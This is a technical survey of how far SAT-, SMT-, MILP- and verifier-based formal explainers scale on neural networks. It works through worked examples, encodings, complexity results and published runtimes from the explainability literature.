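# How large a neural network can SAT, SMT and MILP-based explainers handle?

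## What does a formal explainer compute, and how is its reach measured?

A formal explainer is a program that takes a trained classifier and one input and proves which features of the input are enough to guarantee the classifier's prediction, or which would have to change to alter it. A feature is one entry of the input, such as a pixel in an image or the income field in a loan application. Researchers call the field formal explainability. Marques-Silva (2022) traces it to two teams that independently sought a rigorous alternative to the heuristic methods of the day (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*).

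Heuristic explainers are still much better known than formal ones. LIME and SHAP fit a simple model around the input and take importance scores from it. Anchors looks for a set of features that almost determines the prediction and tests the set by random sampling. None of these methods comes with a guarantee, and Marques-Silva cites an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) compared heuristic explanations with proven ones and found that in most cases the heuristic sets were not sufficient for the prediction.

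The difficulty of proving an explanation depends heavily on the model. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find an explanation in polynomial time. For random forests with thousands of nodes, the problem is hard in theory but manageable in practice. Neural networks are much harder. An explainer has to call a logic solver, an optimisation solver or a neural network verifier many times for a single explanation. How large a network it can handle depends on how hard these calls are, how many it needs, and what the user wants proved.

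### Why, and why not

Write v for the input and c for the class that the network predicts on it. A set S of features is sufficient if every allowed input that agrees with v on S also gets class c:

for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then the prediction on x is c.

The set of all features always passes this test but is uninformative, so the interesting sets are those with no unnecessary features. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed, because freeing any one of them would let some allowed input get a different class. It answers the question "why this prediction?". *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) lists two other names for it, "sufficient reason" and "PI-explanation", where PI stands for prime implicant, the corresponding notion in logic. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*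 (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses "optimal robust explanation" for the variant in which the free features may move only a limited distance.

Minimality means that no proper subset of S is sufficient. A set of 50 features has about 10¹⁵ subsets, but we only need to test the 50 that leave out one feature. This is because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. If any proper subset were sufficient, at least one of those 50 would be too.

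A contrastive explanation shows why the model did not make some other prediction. It is a set Y of features such that some allowed input differs from v only in features from Y and gets a class other than c, and no proper subset of Y has this property. For a rejected loan applicant, it is a set of features that could be changed to get the loan approved, where changing only some of them would not be enough.

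### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with three features, each between 0 and 1, and a single ReLU. A ReLU is the function max(0, z), which most networks in this literature apply between their layers. The network predicts class 1 if

ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) > 0.5

and class 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 1) the ReLU gives 3, so the prediction is class 1.

The deletion algorithm can find an explanation for a prediction. Logicians had long used it to shrink inconsistent sets of clauses before *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied it to neural networks. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its given value, then frees them one at a time. After each one, the solver checks whether the prediction can change while the freed features vary. If the solver proves that it cannot, the newly freed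 feature stays free. If the solver finds a counterexample, the feature goes back to its given value and becomes part of the explanation.

All the weights here are positive, so the worst that can happen to the prediction is for every free feature to drop to 0. That makes each query a single sum:

| Traversal order | Features free in the query | Lowest output of the ReLU | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
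| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | proved, so 1 stays free |
| | 1 and 2 | 0 | counterexample (0, 0, 1), so keep 2 |
| | 1 and 3 | 0 | counterexample (0, 1, 0), so keep 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | proved, so 3 stays free |
| | 2 and 3 | 1 | proved, so 2 stays free |
| | 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | counterexample (0, 0, 0), so keep 1 |

The order 1, 2, 3 yields {2, 3}, and the order 3, 2, 1 yields {1}. Both are abductive explanations. When features 2 and 3 are fixed at 1, feature 1 does not affect the class, and both features must stay fixed to guarantee this. When feature 1 is fixed at 1, features 2 and 3 do not affect the class. One pass through the features is enough, because a counterexample found early remains a counterexample however many more features the algorithm frees.

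Only {1} is also a minimum explanation, meaning that no sufficient set has fewer features. The empty set fails, as the last row of the table shows. The gap in size between minimal and minimum explanations can be as wide as the input allows. With n features, the same design predicts class 1 when ReLU((n−1)x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − (n−2)) exceeds 0.5. For n = 784, the number of pixels in a small digit image, a run that frees feature 1 first returns an explanation of 783 features, while a run that leaves feature 1 until last returns an explanation of one feature. Both explanations are minimal and equally well proved.

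The same loop finds contrastive explanations when the test is reversed. It starts with all three features free, where the counterexample (0, 0, 0) exists, and fixes each feature in turn, keeping it fixed only if some counterexample remains. Fixing feature 1 at 1 keeps the ReLU at 1 or more, which rules out every counterexample, so feature 1 must stay free. Fixing feature 2 leaves the counterexample (0, 1, 0), so feature 2 can stay fixed. Fixing feature 3 as well would leave only feature 1 free, and the ReLU would again be at least 1, so feature 3 must stay free. The result is {1, 3}. Swapping features 2 and 3 in the order gives {1, 2}. There are no other contrastive explanations, because freeing any single feature, or features 2 and 3 together, never brings the ReLU below 1.

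### Each kind determines the other

The example has the abductive explanations {1} and {2, 3} and the contrastive explanations {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Hitting both {1, 2} and {1, 3} requires either feature 1 or both features 2 and 3, which are the two abductive explanations. Hitting both {1} and {2, 3} requires feature 1 together with either 2 or 3, which gives the two contrastive explanations.

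This holds for every classifier. Suppose a set S of fixed features contains no feature of some contrastive explanation Y. Then all of Y is free, and by definition some change within Y alters the prediction, so S is not sufficient. Suppose instead that S contains at least one feature of every contrastive explanation. Then no contrastive explanation is entirely free, so no change to the free features can alter the prediction, and S is sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this duality in 2020, building on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. Its main practical use, as *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes, is to list all the explanations of a prediction, since the contrastive explanations found so far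 limit which sets of features can be further abductive explanations. The duality also implies that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in some contrastive one.

### What happens inside a query

The early explainers passed their queries to general-purpose solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment makes it true. According to Marques-Silva, modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles formulas that contain statements from another theory, such as linear inequalities between real numbers. A MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) solver minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. An encoding of a network can use one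 0-or-1 variable per ReLU to record whether it is active. Given enough time, all of these solvers are exact.

The query is a conjunction of constraints. In the example, with feature 3 fixed, these are x₃ = 1, the domains of x₁ and x₂, the equation for the network, and the condition that the output is at most 0.5. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the prediction cannot change.

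A dedicated neural network verifier decides the same query by exploiting the network's layered structure. In the usual design, described by De Palma and colleagues, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds however the free features vary. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If the bound is positive, the prediction cannot change.

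The simplest way to get such a number is to propagate intervals through the network. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this on a toy network with three inputs and only positive weights. On the input (0, 1, 1), the scores are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. They fix features 2 and 3 and let feature 1 range over [0, 1]. The value of one hidden neuron then lies between 3 and 5, and adding up the ranges layer by layer gives [15, 22] for the score of class 1 and [46, 55] for class 2. Since these ranges do not overlap, a handful of additions is enough to prove that features 2 and 3 are sufficient.

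Interval bounds ignore the dependence of neurons on the same inputs, so in deep networks they soon become too wide to prove anything. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly instead bound each neuron from above and below by linear functions. A ReLU whose input z lies between l and u is already linear if l ≥ 0, where its output is z, or if u ≤ 0, where its output is 0. If l < 0 < u, the verifier bounds the ReLU from above by the chord u(z − l)/(u − l) and from below by a line αz, with α between 0 and 1. It substitutes these bounds backwards through the layers until it has a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the input features alone. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute.

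Linear bounds can be too loose to decide a query. Suppose neurons a and b both compute ReLU(x) for an x between −1 and 1, and the margin is 0.25 + a − b. The true margin is always 0.25, because a and b are equal. But the linear bounds treat a and b separately. They give a ≥ x/2 and b ≤ (x + 1)/2, which only guarantee a margin of at least −0.25. No other choice of α gives a tighter bound, so the query stays undecided even though the prediction is safe.

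The verifier then uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided ReLU and splits the query into two subproblems, one where the ReLU's input is at least 0 and one where it is negative. In the contrived case above, one split is enough for a proof, because a and b both equal x when x is at least 0 and both equal 0 otherwise, which makes the margin exactly 0.25 in both subproblems. In general, the verifier searches each subproblem for a counterexample, bounds the margin, and splits again if the bound is not positive. The search ends at the first counterexample, but a proof needs a positive bound on every remaining branch. With n undecided ReLUs, the search can produce up to 2ⁿ branches.

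A complete verifier continues this process until it finds a proof or a counterexample, however long it takes. An incomplete verifier may stop earlier, for instance after the first round of bounds. Its proofs are still valid, but it leaves some queries undecided.

### What the queries cost

Exponential growth of this kind is probably unavoidable in the worst case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method always finds one, or rules it out, in time polynomial in the size of the network. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed a counterexample and ran it through the network, but they did not show that the guessed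 numbers would be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece of each ReLU is active. With these pieces fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can check for a counterexample in polynomial time.

Their argument also shows that if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, the problem becomes polynomial in everything else, including the number of weights, because one can run through all the patterns. An earlier version of the work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), identifies the number of ReLU nodes as the parameter that drives the hardness. The problem remains NP-hard when the network is simplified in other ways, such as by allowing only one hidden layer and one output, or even by limiting weights and biases to three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

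Explaining one prediction with the deletion algorithm takes one query per feature. A 28-by-28 digit image therefore requires 784 queries, or about 13 hours at one minute per query.

Finding a minimum explanation is harder still. It requires determining whether there are k features whose values keep the prediction the same for all values of the others. This puts an "exists" in front of a "for all", adding a search over sets of features to a query that is already hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, when the model is a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network). *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) explains that Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a machine could answer any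 co-NP question in a single step. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP.

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues gave an algorithm that uses hitting sets to find a minimum explanation. It keeps a list of feature sets that any explanation must hit, meaning contain at least one feature from, and repeatedly tests a smallest set that hits everything on the list. On the three-feature network, the list is empty at first, so the first candidate is the empty set. The solver returns (0, 0, 0), in which all three features have changed, so {1, 2, 3} goes on the list. The algorithm might then test feature 2 alone, for which the solver returns (0, 1, 0), adding {1, 3} to the list. Feature 3 alone hits both sets but fails on (0, 0, 1), which adds {1, 2}. Feature 1 is now the only single feature that hits all three sets, and the solver proves it sufficient. Since any smaller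 candidate would miss a set on the list, {1} is a minimum explanation. This run took four queries, one more than deletion. In the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, which is why most later work on neural networks computes minimal explanations instead.

Worst-case results do not determine what is feasible on trained networks. Marques-Silva calls it a common misconception that computationally hard problems cannot be solved in practice, and the record of SAT solvers supports him. But he also writes that scalability remains a challenge for neural networks, so how large a network explainers can handle has to be measured.

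### What a timeout takes away

In practice, each query has a time limit. If the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample within it, the verifier returns "unknown". The deletion algorithm then keeps the feature, which is the only safe choice.

The resulting set is still sufficient. The algorithm frees a feature only after the verifier proves that the prediction holds when that feature and all previously freed ones vary together. The last such proof covers exactly the features that are free at the end of the run. If no query succeeds, all features remain fixed, and the set is trivially sufficient.

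After a timeout, the set is no longer guaranteed to be minimal, because minimality requires a counterexample for every feature in the set, and the algorithm has none for a feature it kept after a timeout. In the earlier example with the order 3, 2, 1, if the query with features 2 and 3 free times out, the algorithm keeps feature 2. It then frees features 1 and 3, finds the counterexample (0, 1, 0), and keeps feature 1. It returns {1, 2}, which is sufficient, but feature 1 alone would also have been sufficient.

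De Palma and colleagues show the same effect on a small network with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer data. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can all vary, finds a counterexample for feature 6, times out on 7, proves that 8 can also vary, and times out on 9. The explanation is therefore {6, 7, 9}, but features 7 and 9 may be included only because the verifier timed out. An incomplete verifier has the same effect when it leaves a query undecided, even if it returns within a fraction of a second.

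For contrastive explanations, the roles of proofs and counterexamples are reversed. A single counterexample shows that a set of changes works, and this result holds even if other solver calls time out. Proofs are needed to show that no smaller part of the set would work.

### Six figures for each result

The claim that a tool "explains networks with 10,000 neurons" omits most of the information needed to compare it with another tool. For each result, the later sections report six figures, or as many of them as were published.

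- The number of input features, which sets the number of queries. For colour images the way of counting matters: a 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values, and an explainer may free them singly or pixel by pixel.
- The number of ReLUs, as a guide to the difficulty of each query. It is a rough one, since only the undecided ReLUs cause splits. The one ReLU in the three-feature network is undecided only when all three features are free.
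- The number of parameters, which is how the size of large AI models is usually given. It can be a poor guide to difficulty. A dense layer that connects 784 pixels to 100 ReLUs has 78,500 parameters; a convolutional layer that slides 16 small filters of 3 by 3 pixels over the same image has 160 parameters and, with padding at the edges, 12,544 ReLUs.
- The perturbation radius ε, the largest amount by which each free feature may move from its given value. In the three-feature example any radius below 0.625 makes even the empty set sufficient.
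- The time per explanation, together with the time limit per query where the authors give one. A short limit makes a run faster and tends to leave more features in the set.
- The guarantee delivered. A minimum explanation is the strongest, then a minimal one, then a sufficient set whose minimality nobody has proved.

Evaluations should report the size of an explanation alongside its guarantee. A sufficient set of 700 out of 784 pixels comes with a valid proof, but it leaves the user with nearly the whole image to look at.

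## What could the first SAT, SMT and MILP explainers handle?

The first solver-based explainers for neural networks handled one hidden layer of up to 20 ReLUs. Ignatiev and colleagues presented these results at the AAAI conference in 2019. They ran the deletion algorithm once with SMT solvers and once with a MILP solver. They set no perturbation radius, so a free feature could take any value in its domain. Both kinds of solver needed the network written as a set of constraints.

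### A ReLU as linear constraints

A MILP solver only accepts linear constraints, and a ReLU is not linear. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore used an encoding that Fischetti and Jo had published in 2018. For a neuron with weights a₁, …, aₙ and bias b, it has a variable y for the output, a second variable s, and a 0-or-1 variable d:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b = y − s

d = 1 → y ≤ 0

d = 0 → s ≤ 0

y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0

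The lines with arrows are indicator constraints. The solver enforces the inequality on the right only if d has the value on the left. If d is 1, y must be 0, and s is the amount by which the weighted sum falls below zero. If d is 0, s must be 0, and y equals the weighted sum.

The neuron from the three-feature network computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1). On the input (1, 1, 1), the sum is 3. Setting d = 0 gives s = 0 and y = 3, the correct output. Setting d = 1 would require y = 0 and s = −3, which violates s ≥ 0. On (0, 0, 0), the sum is −1, so d has to be 1, with y = 0 and s = 1. Without the indicator constraints, y = 5 and s = 2 would also satisfy the equation for (1, 1, 1), and the solver could return any output of 3 or more.

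A query adds constraints that fix some features and require the prediction to change, here y ≤ 0.5. If feature 1 is fixed at 1 and the other two are free, the equation becomes 1 + x₂ + x₃ = y − s. If d = 1, then s would be −1 − x₂ − x₃, which is negative. If d = 0, then y is at least 1, which contradicts y ≤ 0.5. Both cases fail, so the solver has proved that features 2 and 3 can vary without changing the prediction. If only feature 3 is fixed at 1, the sum is 2x₁ + x₂, and the case d = 1 has the solution x₁ = x₂ = 0, which gives the counterexample (0, 0, 1).

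A network with 20 ReLUs has about a million possible settings of the variables d. The solver searches them by branch and bound, much as a verifier does.

The big-M encoding replaces indicator constraints with the inequalities y ≤ M(1 − d) and s ≤ Md, where M must be at least as large as any value y or s can take. If M is too small, the encoding excludes valid inputs, and if it is much too large, the solver's bounds become weak. The encoding therefore requires computing good bounds for each neuron first. Ignatiev and colleagues preferred indicator constraints because MILP solvers accept them directly. They also left out the final softmax layer, since it does not affect which class has the highest score.

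### Twelve tables

Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons on twelve public datasets, with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 samples each. All networks reached at least 92% accuracy. The MILP solver was CPLEX, and the SMT solver was Yices2, the fastest of four that they had tried. Everything ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The averages per explanation were as follows, with a dash for runs that did not finish:

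| Dataset | Features | Minimal: size | MILP (s) | SMT (s) | Minimum: size | MILP (s) | SMT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 14 | 8.79 | 0.33 | 1.38 | – | – | – |
| auto | 25 | 19.99 | 0.36 | 2.69 | – | – | – |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | 5.08 | – | – | – |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 4.86 | 0.41 | 2.18 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 | – |
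| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 0.34 | – | 8.92 | 2.03 | – |
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 7.68 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 4.51 | 0.74 | 3.31 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 7.09 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 9.39 | 2.89 | 4.07 |
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 3.46 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 6.44 | 0.67 | 1.61 |

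With MILP, finding a minimal explanation took less than a second on average on every dataset, and the slowest took 2.75 seconds. SMT was usually slower and much less predictable. It was slightly faster on heart-statlog and voting, but it took more than a minute on one sample in cleve and did not finish cleveland.

A dash means that the solver did not explain every sample in the dataset within 1,800 seconds in total, which allows an average of 2.6 to 11 seconds per sample, depending on the dataset. The dashes for minimum explanations on australian, auto and backache therefore show that the solver was too slow on average. It may still have been able to find minimum explanations for many individual samples.

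### From 32 features to 784 pixels

The harder test used MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. The 20-neuron networks have about 15,700 parameters, nearly all of them weights connecting the pixels to the hidden layer.

The MILP solver took 52.86 seconds on average to find a minimal explanation of an image, or about 0.07 seconds per query. On backache, the slowest of the tabular datasets, it took about 0.03 seconds per query. Since the time per query little more than doubled, most of the slowdown came from having 784 queries instead of 32. None of the SMT solvers explained a single image within an hour, even though that allows about 4.6 seconds per query. Neither MILP nor SMT found a minimum explanation of any image in that time.

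The explanations were also large, although all were proven minimal. They contained 63.92% of the pixels on average, about 500 of the 784, and the averages ranged from 46.4% to 80.3%.

The traversal order determined which part of the image the explanations covered. Ignatiev and colleagues at first freed the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the top pixels were already free when the algorithm reached the rest, and the explanations consisted mainly of the bottom of the image. These explanations were logically correct but told the user little about the digit. Freeing the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark pixels first, made the explanations easier to interpret. Even then, no explanation for a 1 followed the shape of the digit. A 1 often fits inside the area of a 3, so some of the blank pixels around it have to stay fixed to rule out the 3.

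Ignatiev and colleagues list several faster engines for neural networks. They did not test them because their program relied on adding and removing constraints between queries without restarting, which the general-purpose solvers supported well. They expected such engines to allow larger networks. Three years later, Marques-Silva still cited this work for an example of a family of classifiers for which existing algorithms were not efficient on large models.

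### Why minimum explanations stall

The hitting-set algorithm for minimum explanations can stop only once its list of sets to hit rules out every set of features smaller than the answer. This happens sooner when each counterexample eliminates many candidates, but some counterexamples eliminate almost none.

For example, a network might predict class 1 if ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ) exceeds k − 0.5, for an input where every feature is 1. If some features are fixed and the others drop to 0, the output is the number of fixed features, so a set is sufficient if and only if it has at least k features. The deletion algorithm finds such a set in n queries, and in this case no smaller set is sufficient.

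The hitting-set algorithm finds the same kind of set, but it also has to show that no set of k − 1 features is enough. In any counterexample, at most k − 1 features are still at 1, and the algorithm adds all the others to its list as one set. A candidate with k − 1 features contains none of this new set only if it is exactly the features that stayed at 1, so each query eliminates at most one candidate of that size. With 14 features and k = 8, the algorithm needs more than 3,400 queries, while deletion needs 14. With 32 features and k = 17, it needs more than 600 million.

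Trained networks are rarely this symmetric, and the algorithm finished on nine of the twelve datasets. The number of features was a poor predictor of whether it would finish, since it did so on spect, with 22 features, but not on australian, with 14. On the nine datasets, it took between about 2 and 48 times as long as deletion with the MILP solver. Choosing the next candidate is also an NP-hard problem, for which Ignatiev and colleagues used a separate solver.

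Another drawback of the hitting-set algorithm is that it produces no explanation if time runs out. Every candidate it tests before the last one is insufficient, so stopping early yields only a lower bound on the explanation's size. Deletion still leaves the user with a sufficient set if stopped early.

Minimum explanations were only slightly smaller than minimal ones. On the nine datasets that have both, minimum explanations contained 52.6% of the features on average, compared with about 58% for minimal ones. Including the three datasets without minimum explanations raises the average for minimal ones to 60.5%. Ignatiev and colleagues considered the overall advantage of minimum explanations questionable, given the extra time they took.

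### Binarized networks as SAT problems

A SAT solver has only true-or-false variables, but it can handle a binarized network, which contains almost no real numbers. The weights and the outputs of the hidden neurons are all −1 or 1. Some real numbers remain in each neuron because training adds a bias and a batch normalisation step, which shifts and rescales the weighted sum before the neuron outputs the sign of the result.

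Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, used an encoding that removes them without any approximation. Write A for the weighted sum of the inputs, b for the bias, and α, γ, μ and σ for the constants of the normalisation. The neuron outputs 1 if

α(A + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

If α and σ are positive, this is the same as A ≥ μ − b − γσ/α. The left side is a sum of ones and minus ones, so it is a whole number. The right side is a constant, so we can round it up to a whole number without changing the neuron's behaviour on any input.

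Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights 1, 1 and −1, and the constants are b = 0.1, μ = 0.5, α = 1, σ = 2 and γ = −0.1. The threshold is then 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, which rounds up to 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is at least 1 exactly when at least two of the conditions x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = −1 hold. On input (1, 1, 1), two conditions hold and the original formula gives 0.2, so the neuron outputs 1. On input (1, −1, 1), only one holds and the formula gives −0.8, so the neuron outputs −1.

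A condition of the form "at least k of these n statements are true" is a cardinality constraint. For this neuron, six clauses are enough to tie the output to the constraint. Three of them, one for each pair of statements, make the output 1 if both statements in the pair are true. The other three make the output −1 if both are false. For larger neurons, listing all the combinations would take far too many clauses, so Narodytska and colleagues used a sequential counter, which goes through the statements one at a time and uses extra variables to record how many have been true so far.

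Their networks had three internal blocks, with 25 neurons per layer on average. They trained one on each of three tabular datasets, about income, loans and repeat offending. The resulting formulas had between 21,000 and 75,000 variables and between 80,000 and 290,000 clauses. These formulas are small for a modern SAT solver, although the number of clauses doesn't reliably predict how hard a formula is to solve.

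Narodytska and colleagues used these formulas to check heuristic explanations from Anchors, not to compute explanations. Anchors estimates the precision of each feature set, which is the fraction of inputs with the same values on those features that also get the same class. A set with precision 1 is sufficient. Narodytska and colleagues estimated the precision independently by counting the formula's solutions with and without the condition that the class stays the same.

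Anchors estimated precision at about 0.99 on average. Its estimates differed from those based on counting by an average of 0.13 for the loan data, 0.25 for repeat offending and 0.34 for income, and they tended to be too high. The counts are approximate too. The counting tool, ApproxMC3, guarantees with at least 80% probability that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true one, though its errors are usually far smaller in practice. Narodytska and colleagues showed that networks of this size can be encoded as a SAT formula, but they gave no runtimes, so the experiment doesn't show how long finding a minimal explanation would take.

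### Compiling the whole network into a circuit

Knowledge compilation avoids asking a solver the same kind of question hundreds of times by translating the network once into a form in which such questions are easy to answer. Shih, Choi and Darwiche used it in 2018 to explain Bayesian network classifiers, and *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) extended it to neural networks.

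They considered networks whose inputs are 0 or 1 and whose neurons output 1 if the weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights can be any real numbers. Their example is a neuron that outputs 1 if 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. If C is 0, the neuron outputs 1 when A or B is 1, and if C is 1, both have to be 1. This is the same rule as for the binarized neuron above, "at least two of A, B and not C", with different weights. Each such neuron is therefore a logical function, and so is a network of them.

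Shi and colleagues translate each neuron into a small decision diagram, connect the diagrams the way the neurons are connected, and compile the result into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). An SDD is a logical circuit whose restricted structure makes many questions about it easy to answer. For example, a program can check whether any input satisfies the circuit in time proportional to the circuit's size. Compilation is the hard step, because the circuit can be exponentially larger than the network.

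The network in their case study distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. A 3-by-3 filter turned the image into a 7-by-7 grid, a 2-by-2 filter turned this into a 3-by-3 grid, and a single neuron combined the nine results. The network had 59 neurons but only about 25 parameters, because the neurons in each grid shared their weights. It still reached 98.74% accuracy. The compiled SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

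Shi and colleagues used this circuit to find shortest explanations, which this report calls minimum. For one image of a 0, three white pixels out of 256 were enough to guarantee that the network predicts 0, whatever the colours of the other 253. To demonstrate this, they kept the three pixels and filled in the rest so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. This explanation is far smaller than a 500-pixel explanation of an MNIST digit, and its guarantee is far stronger. But the network is simpler, its inputs have only two values, and Shi and colleagues did not publish how long the compilation took.

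Compilation also depends heavily on the details of the trained network. Two networks with the same architecture were trained to tell 1 from 2, starting from different random weights, and one compiled to 1,298 nodes and the other to 203. The small filters also help by limiting each neuron in these networks to at most nine inputs. The general method for compiling a single neuron can take time proportional to 2^(n/2) for n inputs, which is infeasible for a neuron connected to all 256 pixels.

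For such neurons, Shi and colleagues rounded the weights to a few digits and treated them as integers. The size of the diagram is then at most proportional to n times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. This allowed neurons to have hundreds of inputs instead of dozens, but each extra digit makes that sum about ten times larger. A single neuron with 256 inputs distinguished 0 from 1 with 97.8% accuracy at one digit of precision and 98.6% at two. At five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Shi and colleagues concluded that SAT-based methods inherently scale better, while compilation can answer more kinds of questions, such as how many pixels one has to flip on average to change the prediction.

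More recent work with SAT solvers still uses small networks. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) uses both a SAT and an SMT solver to compute abductive explanations for spiking networks. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over several time steps, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets to zero. The networks classify MNIST digits and have 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons, with weights limited to either 0 and 1 or −1, 0 and 1.

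The formula has to describe how the neurons behave over all the time steps, and Kar and colleagues note that more steps make it significantly harder to find an explanation. But with 128 hidden neurons and all ten digits, the network's accuracy fell from 92.16% with four steps to 87.00% with one. The hidden layer is wider than in 2019, and the task now covers ten digits instead of two, but the network still has only one hidden layer, and its designers had to restrict its weights to make it suitable for a solver.

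### Gradients in place of the deeper layers

Researchers applied SMT to a full-size image classifier as early as 2020, but their formula described only a small part of the network. In *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) first tried to encode a complete network, an MNIST digit classifier with 32 hidden ReLUs and ten outputs. For each image, they used the SMT solver z3 to look for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction when all others are set to zero.

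This is a weaker requirement than sufficiency because it concerns only one replacement image for each set of pixels. Even so, Sahoo and colleagues report that the solver handled only 41 of 100 images, or 34 of 100 according to an appendix, where the limit was 60 minutes per image. Those 34 images took about 36 minutes on average, and none was a 0 or a 3.

Their method for larger networks, SMUG, includes only the first layer in the formula. It uses Integrated Gradients, a heuristic that estimates how much each value contributes to an output by adding up gradients along a path from zero to that value. Sahoo and colleagues apply this heuristic to the first layer's outputs and select the k neurons with the highest scores. They then use the solver to find the smallest set of pixels that keeps each of these neurons above a fraction γ of its original output, again with all other pixels set to zero.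 These constraints are linear because the only operation between the pixels and the selected neurons is a weighted sum.

They applied SMUG to Inception-v1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, on 3,304 images of 224 by 224 pixels from the ImageNet dataset. They chose k = 3,000 and γ = 0, so the selected neurons only had to remain active. To save time, they treated each block of 4 by 4 pixels as one feature, which leaves 3,136 features. The selected pixels covered 17.7% of the image on average, compared with 43.3% when they skipped the solver and took all the pixels connected to the selected neurons.

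The solver's guarantee covers only the first-layer constraints, not Inception-v1's prediction. Integrated Gradients does not prove that the selected neurons determine the class. With γ = 0, these neurons may also become much weaker, and the other neurons can change in any way. The deeper layers could turn any of these changes into a different prediction.

Setting pixels to zero would break the guarantee even if the formula covered the whole network. For example, a network with two features might predict class 1 if ReLU(x₁ − x₂) exceeds 0.5. For the input (1, 0), keeping feature 1 and setting feature 2 to zero leaves the input unchanged, so feature 1 alone passes the test. But if feature 2 rises to 1, the ReLU drops to 0 and the prediction changes. The only sufficient set contains both features. The sets that SMUG finds on ImageNet are therefore neither abductive explanations nor proven sufficient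 sets. Sahoo and colleagues present them as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most for the prediction.

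## What was gained by limiting how far the input may change?

In the 2019 experiments, a free pixel could change from black to white, and the largest network that the MILP and SMT solvers explained had 20 ReLUs. Later explainers let each free feature move only a limited distance from its given value. Researchers could then pass the queries to neural network verifiers, and they obtained proven minimal explanations for networks with 300 ReLUs and proven sufficient sets for a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs. But the guarantee covers only inputs close to the given one.

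### A robustness query with some features fixed

A distance-restricted explanation comes with a radius ε. A set S of features is sufficient within this radius if

for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i, then the prediction on x is c.

La Malfa, Michelmore and colleagues had already limited the changes in this way for text classifiers in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021). Huang and Marques-Silva gave a general definition for both abductive and contrastive explanations in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, and proved that each kind still determines the other. An explanation over the whole domain is the special case in which ε is large enough to allow every input.

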